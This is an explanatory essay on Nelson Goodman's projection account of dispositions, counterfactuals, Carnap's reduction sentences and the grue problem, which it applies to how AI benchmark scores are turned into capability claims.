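# Goodman's projection account of dispositions and the inference from tested to untested cases

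## Disposition words and the things that were never tested

Nelson Goodman's projection account of dispositions is a theory of what people do when they call a thing flexible, soluble or inflammable. Goodman, an American philosopher, presented it in lectures at the University of London in 1953 and published it in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Of the things that people have put under pressure, some bent and some did not. On Goodman's view, to call an untested thing flexible is to extend that observed distinction to it, a step he called projection. This turns an old puzzle about hidden powers in things into a question about evidence, namely which extensions from examined to unexamined cases are legitimate and why. The question is now also a practical one, because developers test AI systems on a limited number of problems and then describe what the systems can do in general.

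A thin steel rod might go from the mill to a warehouse and then to the scrap furnace without anyone ever bending it. Any metalworker would still call it flexible. Its length and weight are facts about the rod as it was, but its flexibility seems to concern a bending that never took place. Similarly, a developer might withdraw an AI model after a year in which nobody asked it to add two particular forty-digit numbers. People who had used the model for arithmetic might well insist that it could have done this sum. If they are right, it isn't because the model got the sum right, since nobody ever gave it the sum.

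The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions gives the example of a glass vase whose owner hopes it will never break. The vase's fragility seems to be a real property, one it shares with china cups and ancient manuscripts. Yet an object does not seem to need to do anything to have the dispositions it has. Two objects could behave alike for as long as they exist and still differ in what they might have done, which is an odd way for objects to differ. Goodman said that dispositions strike us as "ethereal" compared with an object's overt behavior.

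### Manifest and dispositional predicates

A predicate is a word or phrase that is true or false of things. Goodman called predicates such as "bends", "burns" and "dissolves" manifest. They describe something that actually happens to a thing. Dispositional predicates, such as "flexible", "inflammable" and "soluble", describe what a thing can or would do, whether or not it ever does.

English often marks dispositional predicates with the ending "-ible" or "-able", but the ending is a poor guide. Goodman remarked that "hard" is dispositional too, since a hard thing is one that can resist scratching by most other things. So is "red", if a red thing is one that looks a certain way in a certain light, since it can be red in a dark cupboard. Most words for the lasting features of things are dispositional, and one has to look to words for events to find clearly manifest predicates. A philosopher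 who finds "flexible" suspicious therefore can't just give it up and keep the other descriptive words, because most of them are dispositional too.

Goodman did not claim that the line between the two kinds lies in the same place for every purpose. It may depend on the system of description, since one theorist may define a predicate that another takes as basic. This fits his earlier doctoral thesis, in which he agreed with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that the starting elements of such a system are a matter of choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014). His account of dispositions needs only that people in a given inquiry can tell which words report what happened.

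### What Goodman would not take for granted

Goodman (1906–1998) graduated from Harvard in 1928 and directed an art gallery in Boston until 1940. He was ineligible for Harvard's graduate fellowships because he was Jewish, and he finished his doctorate only in 1941. He taught at the University of Pennsylvania from 1946 to 1964 and later at Harvard, and he wrote on logic, science and the arts. In 1947 he and W. V. Quine opened a joint paper by declaring that they did not believe in abstract objects, which for them included numbers, properties and sets.

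Goodman was equally strict in the London lectures, where he refused to take certain notions as understood until somebody explained them. Three of these bear directly on dispositions. He would not appeal to powers, because saying that the rod has a power to bend is just another way of calling it flexible. He also would not appeal to possible events, such as a bending that did not occur but might have, or to counterfactuals, which are conditional statements about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. He allowed himself only actual things and what actually happens to them. He then had to explain how people can rightly apply "flexible" to a thing when they have only actual events to go on.

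Many philosophers find Goodman's restriction too strict. It leaves chemists free to use "soluble", which they do without trouble, but it rules out any explanation of the word that already contains the difficulty. Even a reader who accepts powers has a reason to follow Goodman. If rods do have real powers to bend, somebody must still find out which of the untested rods have them, and the only evidence will be how other rods, or the same rod on other days, behaved. Finding this out is therefore a case of the general problem of induction, the problem of what entitles anyone to reason from the observed to the unobserved.

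### Two readings that fail

Perhaps "flexible" just abbreviates a longer phrase built from manifest words. The obvious candidate is "bends whenever it is under pressure". Write P(x, t) for "x is under pressure at time t" and B(x, t) for "x bends at time t". The proposal is then:

x is flexible if and only if, for every time t, if P(x, t) then B(x, t).

The trouble lies in the word "if", which in this formula excludes only one thing, a time at which x is under pressure and does not bend. A granite block that nobody ever presses has no such time in its history. It therefore satisfies the formula and comes out flexible. By the same reasoning it also satisfies "never bends when under pressure", so a parallel definition of "rigid" would make the block rigid and flexible at once. The proposal gives sensible verdicts about things that somebody has pressed and worthless ones about everything else,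 and it was for everything else that people wanted the word. (Carnap's "reduction sentences" avoid the false verdict by giving no verdict on untested things.)

One might reply that the formula leaves out the "would". The rod would bend if someone pressed it, and the granite would not. This second reading is much closer to what people mean, but Goodman had two complaints about it.

His first complaint was that counterfactuals are no clearer than dispositions. He had worked on them in the 1940s, using the example of a match that nobody strikes. People accept that the match would have lit if someone had struck it, because it was dry and there was air around it. But the match did not in fact light, and someone who held that fact fixed, along with the air and the striking, could conclude instead that the match would not have been dry. To block this conclusion, a theory of counterfactuals has to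 state which facts to hold fixed when imagining the striking. The natural answer, the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, is itself a counterfactual, so explaining each counterfactual requires another, without end.

The other complaint is that the counterfactual and the disposition statement can differ in truth value. A piece of dry wood in a chamber with no oxygen would not burn if someone heated it there, but it is still inflammable. "Inflammable" describes the state of the wood, while the conditional also depends on what surrounds it. Adding "in the presence of oxygen" to the conditional handles this case, but there are other ways to stop wood from burning, and nobody has a complete list. "In suitable conditions" covers them all, but it makes the explanation of "inflammable" circular, because the suitable conditions are the ones in which inflammable things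 burn when heated.

### Models, items, scores and capability claims

An AI model here means a program whose behavior depends on a very large collection of numbers, which its developers set by training the program on data. A language model takes in text and produces text. Testers commonly measure how well a model does something with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks called items. The score is usually the proportion of items on which the model's output was correct.

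In a recent example from theoretical physics, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in *TheoPhysEval*. They wanted problems whose answers were easy to check and hard to guess, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. One concerns the flow of a fluid over a flat plate, another the behavior of black strings in a curved spacetime. The researchers gave the problems to agents, language models that can use tools such as web search and can write and run code. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems (98%). Without internet access, it scored 92%. Such a score therefore describes a model together with the conditions in which it works.

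Each of those 49 successes was an event in which the agent, on a certain run, produced an answer that matched the key. "Answered this item correctly" is a manifest predicate, just as "bent" is, and a score is the number of such events divided by the number of items. Chandra and colleagues conclude from their results that the best current agents can accurately perform the concrete calculations that research across theoretical physics requires. Unlike a score, this is a capability claim, a statement that an AI model can do a kind of task, including instances it was not given, so it covers calculations that no one has yet written down. They decline to make the wider claim that agents excel at physics research as a whole, since a physicist must also construct theories, choose the right questions and turn those questions into calculations. The fifty recorded outcomes are the same for both claims.

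How much a capability claim adds to the test record depends on the kind of task. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability as a summary of how a model responds across a whole family of tasks. In its arithmetic example, each item asks for the sum of a pair of whole numbers (a, b), and a judge records an error whenever the output differs from a + b. The family contains all of the infinitely many such pairs, so any actual test leaves out nearly all of them. There are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of positive two-digit numbers, however, and a tester could run through them all in an afternoon. Even then, the claim that a model "can add two-digit numbers" would go beyond the test record, because people who make it mean that the model will also add correctly tomorrow and when the request is worded differently.

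Testers don't always decide which of these things they are reporting. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. Everyday claims about models go further than either quantity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a reader who learns that a model passed 430 of 500 questions and concludes that it has strong reasoning ability. That conclusion also covers other wordings, other task formats and actual use.

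Both failed readings of "flexible" have counterparts here. "Gets every problem of this kind right when given one" is true of any model, however weak, that nobody has ever given such a problem. Harding and Sharadin defend a version of the "would" reading in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They propose, roughly, that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it tried. They count a model as trying to add when its output is best explained as directed at adding. The conditional has to hold in at least one set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the request, but not in all of them. This handles the analogue of the wood without oxygen. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful text a model produces, the model and filter together can't deliver such a text, but the model still has the ability to produce one.

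Harding and Sharadin had good reasons for wanting more than a tally of successes. Their running example is Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen all the vases before and memorized their labels. He may be hopeless with a new vase. In another case, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The output is correct, but no one would take it as evidence that the model can add. To detect such cases, they would vary the input. If the model can add, its output should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+".

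Such tests are valuable, and Goodman could have welcomed them, since every altered question a tester puts to the model produces one more actual event. But they do not remove his difficulty with "would", because the conditional also covers questions that no tester ever asks, and for those there is no event to consult. Harding and Sharadin themselves accept that behavioral evidence never fully settles how best to explain a model's output.

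People seldom make a capability claim for its own sake. Drawing on Goodman, Reynolds (2026) describes what usually follows in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A model scores well on a broad set of tests, someone credits it with general reasoning, and a firm therefore expects a product built from the model to do professional work. Further expectations about human review and savings then support a decision to use the product. Reynolds distinguishes four things in this sequence: the answers to the benchmark, the output of the finished application, the work after people have reviewed it, and the consequences of the policy. The score records only the first. The capability claim usually justifies the inference from the benchmark to the application, much as calling a rod "flexible" lets a builder rely on it before anyone has bent it.

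## From "flexes" to "flexible": how Goodman extends a predicate

Having rejected both readings of "flexible", Goodman had only actual bendings to work with. He began by dividing things into brief temporal segments, such as a particular rod from noon until a minute past, because things gain and lose dispositions. A rubber hose bends in July and cracks in a hard frost, so whether it is flexible depends on the time.

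Dividing a rod into temporal segments also shows how little a test covers. Someone who presses the rod at noon tests only one segment. The rod at three o'clock is another segment, which nobody has tested, so calling it flexible goes beyond what happened. This inference is usually safe, though engineers who worry about metal fatigue are more cautious about it.

A segment flexes if it bends under suitable pressure, and it fails to flex if it is under suitable pressure and does not bend. A segment under no pressure does neither. "Fails to flex" is therefore narrower than "does not flex", which is true even of the granite block that nobody ever presses. Among things under suitable pressure, the flexible ones are those that flex and the inflexible ones are those that fail to flex. As long as people talk only about tested things, "flexible" gives them no trouble, because they could say "flexes"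 instead.

People extend this division to untested things, so Goodman needed a way to say which of them fall on which side, using only manifest predicates. He looked for an auxiliary predicate, a second manifest predicate that untested things can also satisfy and that accompanies flexing in every tested case. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, explains that causal principles or laws have to connect this second predicate with bending under pressure. If they do, it can define "flexible".

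Goodman pointed out in a note that getting from "bends" to "flexible" takes two steps. The first, from "bends" to "flexes", removes cases where the heat or load was far outside what counts as suitable. A steel girder bends in a burning building, and a rail bends under a derailed locomotive, but nobody calls either one flexible as a result. The second step, from "flexes" to "flexible", adds the untested things that belong with the ones that flexed.

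To decide which things to remove, a tester has to define "suitable" pressure in manifest terms, such as a certain force at the midpoint of the rod at room temperature. If "suitable" meant "the pressure under which flexible things bend", the definition would be circular. Still, everything she removes did bend, and it was under some definite pressure when it did. Dispositions are puzzling because she also adds things that have never bent.

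### Ten rods

Imagine ten steel rods during a single minute. A metallurgist puts six of them under suitable pressure. Four flex and two fail to flex. She also examines all ten with a spectroscope, an instrument that spreads light by wavelength. She finds a certain pattern in the four that flexed, in neither of the two that failed to flex, and in three of the four that she has not pressed.

| Rods | Under suitable pressure | What happened | Pattern | Flexible, going by the pattern |
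|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | flexed | yes | yes |
| 5–6 | yes | failed to flex | no | no |
| 7–9 | no | nothing | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | nothing | no | no |

Before she looked through the spectroscope, the tests had classified only six of the ten rods. Each of the other four could be flexible or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to extend the classification to all ten, all consistent with the tests. The narrowest counts only the four rods that flexed as flexible. The broadest adds all four untested rods, making eight, and matches the failed definition from before, "bends whenever it is under pressure". Of the rest, four have five flexible rods, six have six and four have seven.

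The metallurgist picks one of these sixteen by defining a flexible rod as one that shows the pattern. This puts rods 7, 8 and 9 with the four that flexed, making seven flexible rods in all, and rod 10 with the two that didn't flex. The definition doesn't mention powers or bendings that might have happened. But if she later presses a rod with the pattern and it stays straight, she will have to give up the definition or find something wrong with the test.

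### Why the pattern?

So far there is no reason to prefer the pattern to its competitors. Suppose that the mill made rods 1 to 4 and rod 10 on a Tuesday and the others on a Thursday. "Made on a Tuesday" fits the six tests exactly as well as the pattern does. It would count five rods as flexible, including rod 10 but not rods 7, 8 and 9. No metallurgist would take this predicate seriously, but she can't use the six tests to explain why. She could find a predicate to match any of the sixteen ways, if only by listing the rods to include. Goodman later made the difficulty much worse with an invented color word, "grue", and answered it by looking at which predicates people had projected in the past.

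Goodman thought it said very little to call an untested rod flexible because it is of the same kind as the rods that flexed, since any two things belong together in some class. Rods 1 and 10 are both steel rods, and both were made on a Tuesday. If sharing one class were enough, rod 10 would be flexible, but so would rods 5 and 6, which failed. If things of the same kind had to share every class, no two things would be of the same kind. So only some classes can count, and anyone who can say which ones has already chosen between the pattern and the day of the week. By contrast, Sellars (1958) held in *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and the Causal Modalities* that talk of kinds of things, and of how they respond to what people do to them, is more basic than the distinction between the observable and the unobservable.

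Defining flexibility in terms of "essential properties" runs into the same difficulty. The four rods that flexed share many properties, including their weight to the nearest ton. On this definition, an untested rod is flexible if it shares the essential ones. But "essential" here can only mean essential to being flexible, so the definition doesn't tell us which properties those are.

Microstructure sounds more promising, because metallurgists do explain why some rods bend by describing how their crystals are arranged. But if flexible rods are the ones whose layers of atoms *can* slide past one another, then we have explained "flexible" with another disposition word, applied to smaller things. Physics and chemistry contain many such words. Crane (1995), in his *Introduction* to a book of debate about dispositions, quotes a dictionary of physics that defines valence as the "combining power"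 of an atom, and electric charge as the property that gives rise to a certain interaction between particles. If the description instead avoids such words and gives only, say, the measured distances between atoms, it is one more auxiliary predicate. It may well be a better one than the spectroscopic pattern, but we still need a reason to project it, and calling it a structure doesn't give us one.

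Making microstructure the general answer raises a further problem. Kowalenko notes that what makes a glass fragile is very different from what makes a bridge or a marriage fragile, and that fragile things don't seem to share any microstructure.

People can still define particular dispositions. If the metallurgist knows enough about steel to be confident that the pattern and flexibility go together in rods like these, she may define flexibility by the pattern. She doesn't need a general theory of what makes auxiliary predicates good, just as a doctor doesn't need a theory of evidence to recognize measles. According to Kowalenko, Goodman thought that abundant information could sometimes suggest a predicate that coincides with "flexible" even where nobody has strict laws to connect the two. This matters most for words like "courageous", which people apply quite precisely even though psychologists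 have no strict laws of courage.

People can solve particular cases while the general problem remains unsolved. But each solution relies on what they already believe about which predicates are worth projecting, and Goodman wanted to know what entitles them to those beliefs.

### Carnap's reduction sentences

Rudolf Carnap had offered a way to use disposition words without defining them at all. Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning*, a long paper of 1936 and 1937, considered a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. Nobody ever put the match into water, so the definition "dissolves whenever it is in water" makes it soluble, just as the similar definition made the granite block flexible. He concluded that nobody could define "soluble" by means of the words for the test and its result, and he introduced it with a reduction sentence instead:

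If x is put into water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t.

For a lump of sugar in a cup of tea, this settles the matter. For the burnt match it settles nothing, so the false result goes away. Carried over to the rods, a sentence of this form fixes the six tested rods and leaves the other four open. It is true on all sixteen ways of extending the division. (Carnap's version attaches no time to "soluble", so a thing that dissolved at one trial and not at another would make it contradictory. Goodman's temporal segments avoid this.)

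Carnap had a good reason to stop there. He pointed out that one could turn the reduction sentence into a definition by either denying the disposition to everything untested or granting it to everything untested. With the rods, the first definition gives an answer of four and the second gives eight. But a scientist wants to leave the untested cases open until further research settles some of them one way and some the other. She could then keep her reduction sentence and add another, whereas she would have to revoke a definition and write a new one that contradicted it.

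His example of such growth was the strength of an electric current. One can measure it by the heat in the wire, the movement of a magnetic needle or the amount of silver that the current separates from a solution. Each method has its own reduction sentence. Together, these sentences also imply the factual claim that the needle and silver measurements will agree, which could be false.

Carnap had a way to decide the case of the match, although some of his critics thought he left it undecided forever. He suggested adding the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble in water or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have been in water and have not dissolved, so the match was insoluble too. He said that scientists discover such laws by experiment in cases where a word like "soluble" already has a meaning, and then extend them by convention to cases where it had none.

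Goodman thought Carnap had given up on the problem. In his view, a reduction sentence introduces "soluble" as an undefined primitive, a basic word with a rule attached. Carnap himself had acknowledged that one cannot in general translate a sentence containing such a word into sentences without it. So when a chemist calls an untested lump soluble, she uses a word that nobody has explained for untested things.

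Goodman proposed to avoid having to revoke definitions by defining predicates with a restricted range. The metallurgist can define "flexible steel rod at room temperature" as a steel rod at room temperature that shows the pattern. This is a full definition, so she could replace the phrase with it wherever the phrase occurs. It leaves open whether plastic rods are flexible, as she wants. Once she has studied plastics, she can define a second predicate that covers both materials. She need not revoke the old definition, because it is still correct for the old predicate.

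This seems to me a fair answer to the complaint about revoking.

However, a series of restricted predicates does not explain why people find it so natural to apply a word like "fragile" to new kinds of cases. In *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, Mellor (2000) describes a prefabricated bridge that would break if someone dropped it on the way to the site, but not under ordinary traffic. He calls the bridge fragile in one way and not in the other, but he thinks "fragile" has the same meaning both times, roughly that the thing would break under a fairly sudden and light stress. People who learned the word from dropped cups can therefore apply it to thick glassware that cracks from heat.

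Carnap and Goodman were closer than their dispute suggests. Kowalenko regards their criteria for applying disposition words as virtually the same. Both philosophers decide whether the match was soluble without testing the match itself. In Carnap's law, "wood" serves as an auxiliary predicate. The match was also in a certain box and less than ten centimeters long, but Carnap did not propose that things in the same box are either all soluble or all insoluble. He called the choice of law partly a convention. Goodman wanted to know why people adopt this convention rather than the one about boxes, which is the same question raised by the Tuesday rods.

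### From possible events to induction

Goodman used the same method on talk of possible events in general. Suppose that a train arrives safely, and someone remarks that there would have been an accident if a certain rail had been missing. Goodman replaced this remark, which seems to be about a merely possible accident, with the statement that the actual train was "rail-missing-accidentible" at that time. This predicate is true or false of a real train, just as "flexible" is true or false of a real rod. The method therefore needs no possible accidents or possible bendings, only more predicates for describing actual things.

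Goodman rejected the view that a flexible thing is one that would bend if someone pressed it, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists him among the philosophers who explicitly endorsed it. The two accounts also differ on a case from the same entry, due to C. B. Martin. A device monitors a dead wire and instantly makes it live when a conductor is about to touch it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead. The case is less awkward for Goodman, because he can treat the wire before the contact and the wire during it as different segments. The wire is live during the contact. Before the contact, it lacks whatever auxiliary predicate electricians use for live wires, such as lighting up a detector held nearby.

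Goodman has more trouble with a fragile glass in thick packing material. If somebody strikes the glass and it does not break, it counts as not fragile, provided the blow was suitable. Goodman therefore has to exclude the case by requiring that nothing soft lie between the hammer and the glass. That handles packing material, but as with the wood that lacked oxygen, nobody has a complete list of what else to rule out.

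Once we drop the possible events, the remaining problem is how the metallurgist can use her six results to sort rods she has not pressed. A scientist who has seen many samples of copper conduct electricity and expects the next one to do so faces the same problem. Goodman concluded that the problems of dispositions and induction are aspects of a single problem, how to get from a given set of cases to a wider one.

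The two cases may not be quite the same. The scientist will test the next piece of copper and find out whether she was right, but if a rod goes from the mill to the furnace without anyone pressing it, nothing will ever show whether the metallurgist was right about it. Goodman's method does not need such a check for each rod. The metallurgist judges the auxiliary predicate by the rods that people do press, and then applies it to all rods. This is how people treat unpressed rods in practice. It is harder to say whether the method captures what they mean when they say that such a rod really was flexible, and Goodman's critics have concentrated on this question.

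### The realist objection

Realists about dispositions hold that dispositions are real features of things, whether or not they are ever shown. They complain that Goodman has explained when people apply the word "flexible" but not what makes a rod flexible. Mellor explicitly separates the question of what a dispositional predicate applies to from the question of what in the world makes things satisfy it. As Crane reports, David Armstrong, C. B. Martin and U. T. Place all accept that if a statement is true, something must make it true. For Armstrong, a non-dispositional property such as molecular structure makes it true that sugar is soluble, and the disposition is identical with that property. Martin thought that dispositions are actual even when their manifestations are not, so the unbent rod is flexible now and needs no possible bendings to make it so.

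Crane's more specific objection to Goodman is that if the criterion for a disposition has to be in terms of actual occurrences, we could make no sense of a disposition that never shows itself. He borrows an example from an earlier paper by Mellor. Engineers take precautions at a nuclear power station because the fuel is disposed to explode in certain circumstances, which the precautions are meant to prevent. It would be absurd to say that the precautions have no basis unless they fail somewhere at some time.

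Much of this charge rests on a misreading. Kowalenko points out that Goodman never required anything to be happening in a thing the whole time it has a disposition. A man at a high window would fall if he jumped, and the law of free fall applies to him even if he never does. Similarly, rod 8 is flexible if it satisfies the auxiliary predicate, even if it never bends. Goodman also said only that dispositional predicates *seem* to apply to things because of possible events. He was describing an appearance he meant to explain away, and on this point he and Martin agree.

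The nuclear example shows a limit of the ten-rod case. Some of the rods had flexed and others had failed to, so the metallurgist had a division to project. If no fuel of the relevant sort had ever exploded, the engineers would have no such division. They would have to start from other events, such as the behavior of small samples, and use a theory to infer the explosion. Kowalenko describes something similar for gases deep in Jupiter's atmosphere, where the pressure is higher than any laboratory can produce. Scientists build a simplified model of the planet and cannot be sure that it includes everything relevant. All the evidence still comes from actual events, as Goodman required, but no single auxiliary predicate is enough.

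Goodman can answer the complaint that he has left out what makes a rod flexible by replying as an extensionalist, for whom a definition only has to pick out the right things. His definition is about the rods, not the habits of speakers, so rod 8 would count as flexible even if no one had ever coined the word. If someone asks why rod 8 is flexible and rod 10 is not, he can point to an actual difference between them, such as the pattern or the arrangement of crystals behind it. Armstrong would point to the same difference and add that this structure is the disposition and makes the statement true, but the addition would not help him sort the rods.

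Believing in real powers also doesn't rule out any of the sixteen ways of sorting the ten rods. Kowalenko makes this criticism of realists in a related debate about what fixes the meaning of a rule. Nobody observes the dispositions these realists appeal to, so people have to infer them from events, and the skeptic was asking what justifies that inference.

The reply has a drawback. Kowalenko observes that on Goodman's account a disposition seems to cause nothing itself, since whatever lies behind the auxiliary predicate explains why the rod bends. Goodman probably would not have minded, because he distrusted talk of causal powers. Even Mellor, who believes in real properties, concludes that fragility is not one of them, although temperature is.

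A more serious problem concerns accidental correlations. Suppose that all flexible rods, past, present and future, happen to show the pattern, and no other rods do. Goodman's definition then classifies every actual rod correctly. A realist will still say that a rod could have shown the pattern without being flexible, so "flexible" and "shows the pattern" differ in meaning. Goodman can't say this, because he ruled out talk of what might have been from the start. Anyone who thinks there are facts about what might have been will find his account incomplete. But a builder deciding whether to trust an untested rod needs to know about actual rods, and the realist has no method for learning about them that Goodman lacks.

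### The construction for one test result

The same steps apply to the agent tested on the 50 physics problems set by Chandra and colleagues. Here we sort problems relative to that agent. A run of the agent on a problem corresponds to a rod segment under pressure, and the tester specifies which runs are suitable by fixing the model version, the tools and the instructions. On suitable runs, the agent solved 49 problems and failed to solve one. Some correct outputs would have to be excluded, as the burning girder was. If the agent had found the answer key on a website, its output would match the key, but nobody would count the problem as solved.

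"Solvable by this agent" then extends the division to problems that no one has given it. Even ten such problems can be divided in 1,024 ways. To choose among them, a tester needs an auxiliary predicate, a feature she can find in a problem without running the agent on it. Chandra and colleagues in effect use "concrete calculation of the kind that research in theoretical physics requires". Unlike the pattern in the rods, this fits the problem that the agent failed as well as the ones it solved. It can support the claim that the agent will solve most such problems, but it can't identify the ones the agent will miss. For that, the tester would need a feature that the 49 solved problems share and the failed one lacks. With only one failure, such features are far too easy to find, and the exact number of words in the problem might be one of them.

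## Rival predicates and Goodman's rule for choosing between them

The metallurgist's six tests fitted "made on a Tuesday" as well as they fitted the pattern in the spectroscope. If she had pressed six hundred rods, some Tuesday rod would probably have stayed straight, ruling out the day of the week. But other rival predicates would have remained. A rival predicate agrees with the chosen predicate on every tested case and differs from it on some untested case, and there is always one as long as any case remains untested. Goodman showed this with an example in which only one case is left untested.

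### Twenty-six marbles

A bag holds 26 marbles, each labeled with a different letter of the alphabet. Someone takes out every marble except d and finds that all 25 are red. Most people would expect d to be red too. If asked why, they would probably say that every marble so far has had a certain feature, so the last one probably will too.

The 25 examined marbles share features other than being red. Each also satisfies the predicate "is red and is not marble d, or is marble d and is not red", because each is red and none is d. By the same reasoning that d is probably red, d probably satisfies this predicate too. But d can satisfy it only by not being red. If all that counts is that the examined marbles share a predicate, they support "d is not red" just as well as they support "d is red".

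Nobody would believe on this evidence that d is not red, and Goodman didn't suggest that anyone should. He wanted to know what rule people follow when they ignore the odd predicate. Banning predicates that name a particular marble doesn't solve the problem. If d is the only marble that weighs more than five grams, then projecting "is red and weighs five grams or less, or is not red and weighs more" also leads to the prediction that d is not red, even though the predicate names no marble.

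Goodman raised the difficulty years earlier in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), a three-page comment on attempts by Carnap, Carl Hempel and others to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. In his example, someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the 99 days ending on VE day, the end of the war in Europe, and every marble is red. All 99 marbles also satisfy "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red". Under the definitions Goodman was examining, the draws therefore strongly confirm that the hundredth marble, drawn after VE day, will not be red.

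The same comment gives a numerical example. A machine tosses out one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses, an observer predicts that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. On Hempel's theory, the prediction's degree of confirmation depends on how she describes the same 96 tosses. If she describes them one at a time, a third of them were red, and the prediction gets 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 0.15. If she describes them as 32 groups of three, every group has had the same pattern, and the prediction for the next group gets 1.

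Taking the order of the tosses into account isn't enough to make the grouped description better. Goodman imagined 96 tosses with no regularity. An observer can treat the whole sequence as one pattern, which has turned up in one case out of one, and the hypothesis that the next 96 tosses will repeat it exactly also gets 1. Describing the evidence in more detail therefore doesn't help. People project some of the patterns they have observed and ignore the rest, and Goodman thought that nobody had yet stated how they choose.

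### Grue

Goodman's best-known example is about emeralds. Choose some future time t, say the end of 2030. He introduced the word "grue" with this definition:

x is grue if and only if either x is examined before t and is green, or x is not examined before t and is blue.

This definition doesn't require anything to change color. A green emerald that a jeweler examined last year is grue and will still be grue in 2040. A stone that miners first dig up in 2031 is grue if it is blue, and it may have been blue underground for millions of years. (Some philosophers prefer a variant that leaves out examination. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, counts a thing as grue at a given moment if it is green and the date is before t, or blue and the date is later. On that version a thing that stays grue really does have to turn from green to blue.)

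Suppose that people have examined ten thousand emeralds and that all of them were green. All ten thousand were examined before t, so all of them were grue as well. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same ten thousand cases in their favor and none against. But they disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before t, which is green on one hypothesis and blue on the other. Examining another ten thousand before t would add equally to both. (A mineralogist would object that a blue stone of this sort is an aquamarine by definition. The example needs "emerald" to mean a kind of stone whose color is an open question.)

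A suitable choice of words can make the emeralds support predictions about other things too. Let "emerose" apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is a green emerald and therefore grue. If all emeroses are grue, then roses examined after t will be blue. By this method, the green emeralds would support any prediction.

Most people first object that "grue" is defined in terms of a time and "green" is not. Goodman replied by introducing a second predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green.

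| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could use the same table to define our words. For this person, a thing is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. The definition of "green" would then mention a time, while "grue" would need no such definition. According to *Counterfactuals and Grue*, nobody in the debate disputes this definition, although some philosophers doubt that anyone could have "grue" and "bleen" as a mother tongue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* likewise concludes that depending on a position in time does not by itself bar a concept from induction.

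A predicate can be unfit to project even if it mentions no date. Goodman's example was "third son". If one man in a certain room is a third son, that is no reason to think the others are, whereas the fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some reason to expect other pieces to conduct it.

In 1960, Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein defended the idea that "green" is simpler than "grue". As Dorst reports, they argued that a painter could represent all green things with a single pigment, but would need green for the early grue things and blue for the late ones. Goodman answered that a painter could use black and white cross-hatching for all grue things. This would be odd only by the standard of how people usually paint. If custom is allowed to settle the matter, he said, one might as well appeal directly to people's custom of using "green" and not "grue".

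### The record and the rule

Goodman based his rule on custom. He wanted an accurate statement of which projections are valid, not a proof that certain predictions would come true, which he thought nobody could give. On his view, people justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting each to the other. They give up rules that lead to inferences they cannot accept, and inferences that break rules they are unwilling to change. Dorst points out that most philosophers also want a reason why the accepted projections deserve acceptance.

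The rule starts from what people have actually projected. Someone projects a hypothesis by adopting it after finding that some of its cases are true and before examining the rest. The hypothesis doesn't have to be true or even sensible. People have projected "green" many times, about leaves, gems and copper salts, and before Goodman nobody had projected "grue". Goodman called this record entrenchment. Only actual projections count, because anyone who projected "green" could have projected "grue" instead.

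Strictly, the record belongs to the class of things that a predicate picks out and not to the word. When French speakers project "vert" they add to the entrenchment of "green", and a chemist who coins a new synonym for "soluble" does not have to start from nothing. Goodman called this earned entrenchment. A predicate can also inherit entrenchment from a more general one. The name of a newly discovered metal has no record of its own, but "metal" has a long one, and the new metal is one of the things it covers. Inheritance matters mainly when neither of two competing predicates has earned much more than the other. (It also plays a part in Goodman's account of overhypotheses, more general hypotheses about a whole family of cases.)

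The rule applies to hypotheses of the form "all A are B", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. Such a hypothesis is supported if some examined A is B, and unviolated if no examined A fails to be B. It is unexhausted if some A's remain unexamined. A hypothesis that meets all three conditions is, for short, live. The rest of the rule takes a few more definitions, which Goodman worked out in this form with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler in 1970:

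- Two live hypotheses conflict if they ascribe to some thing two predicates of which only one actually applies to it, and neither hypothesis follows from the other.
- One hypothesis is better entrenched than another if its antecedent or its consequent has a much better record than the matching part of the other hypothesis, and its remaining part has a record at least as good.
- A live hypothesis overrides another if they conflict, it is the better entrenched, and it does not conflict with a hypothesis that is better entrenched still.
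- A hypothesis is **projectible** if it is live and every live hypothesis that conflicts with it has been overridden.
- It is **unprojectible** if it is not live, or if another hypothesis overrides it.
- It is **nonprojectible** if it is live and nothing overrides it, but it conflicts with another live hypothesis that nothing overrides either.

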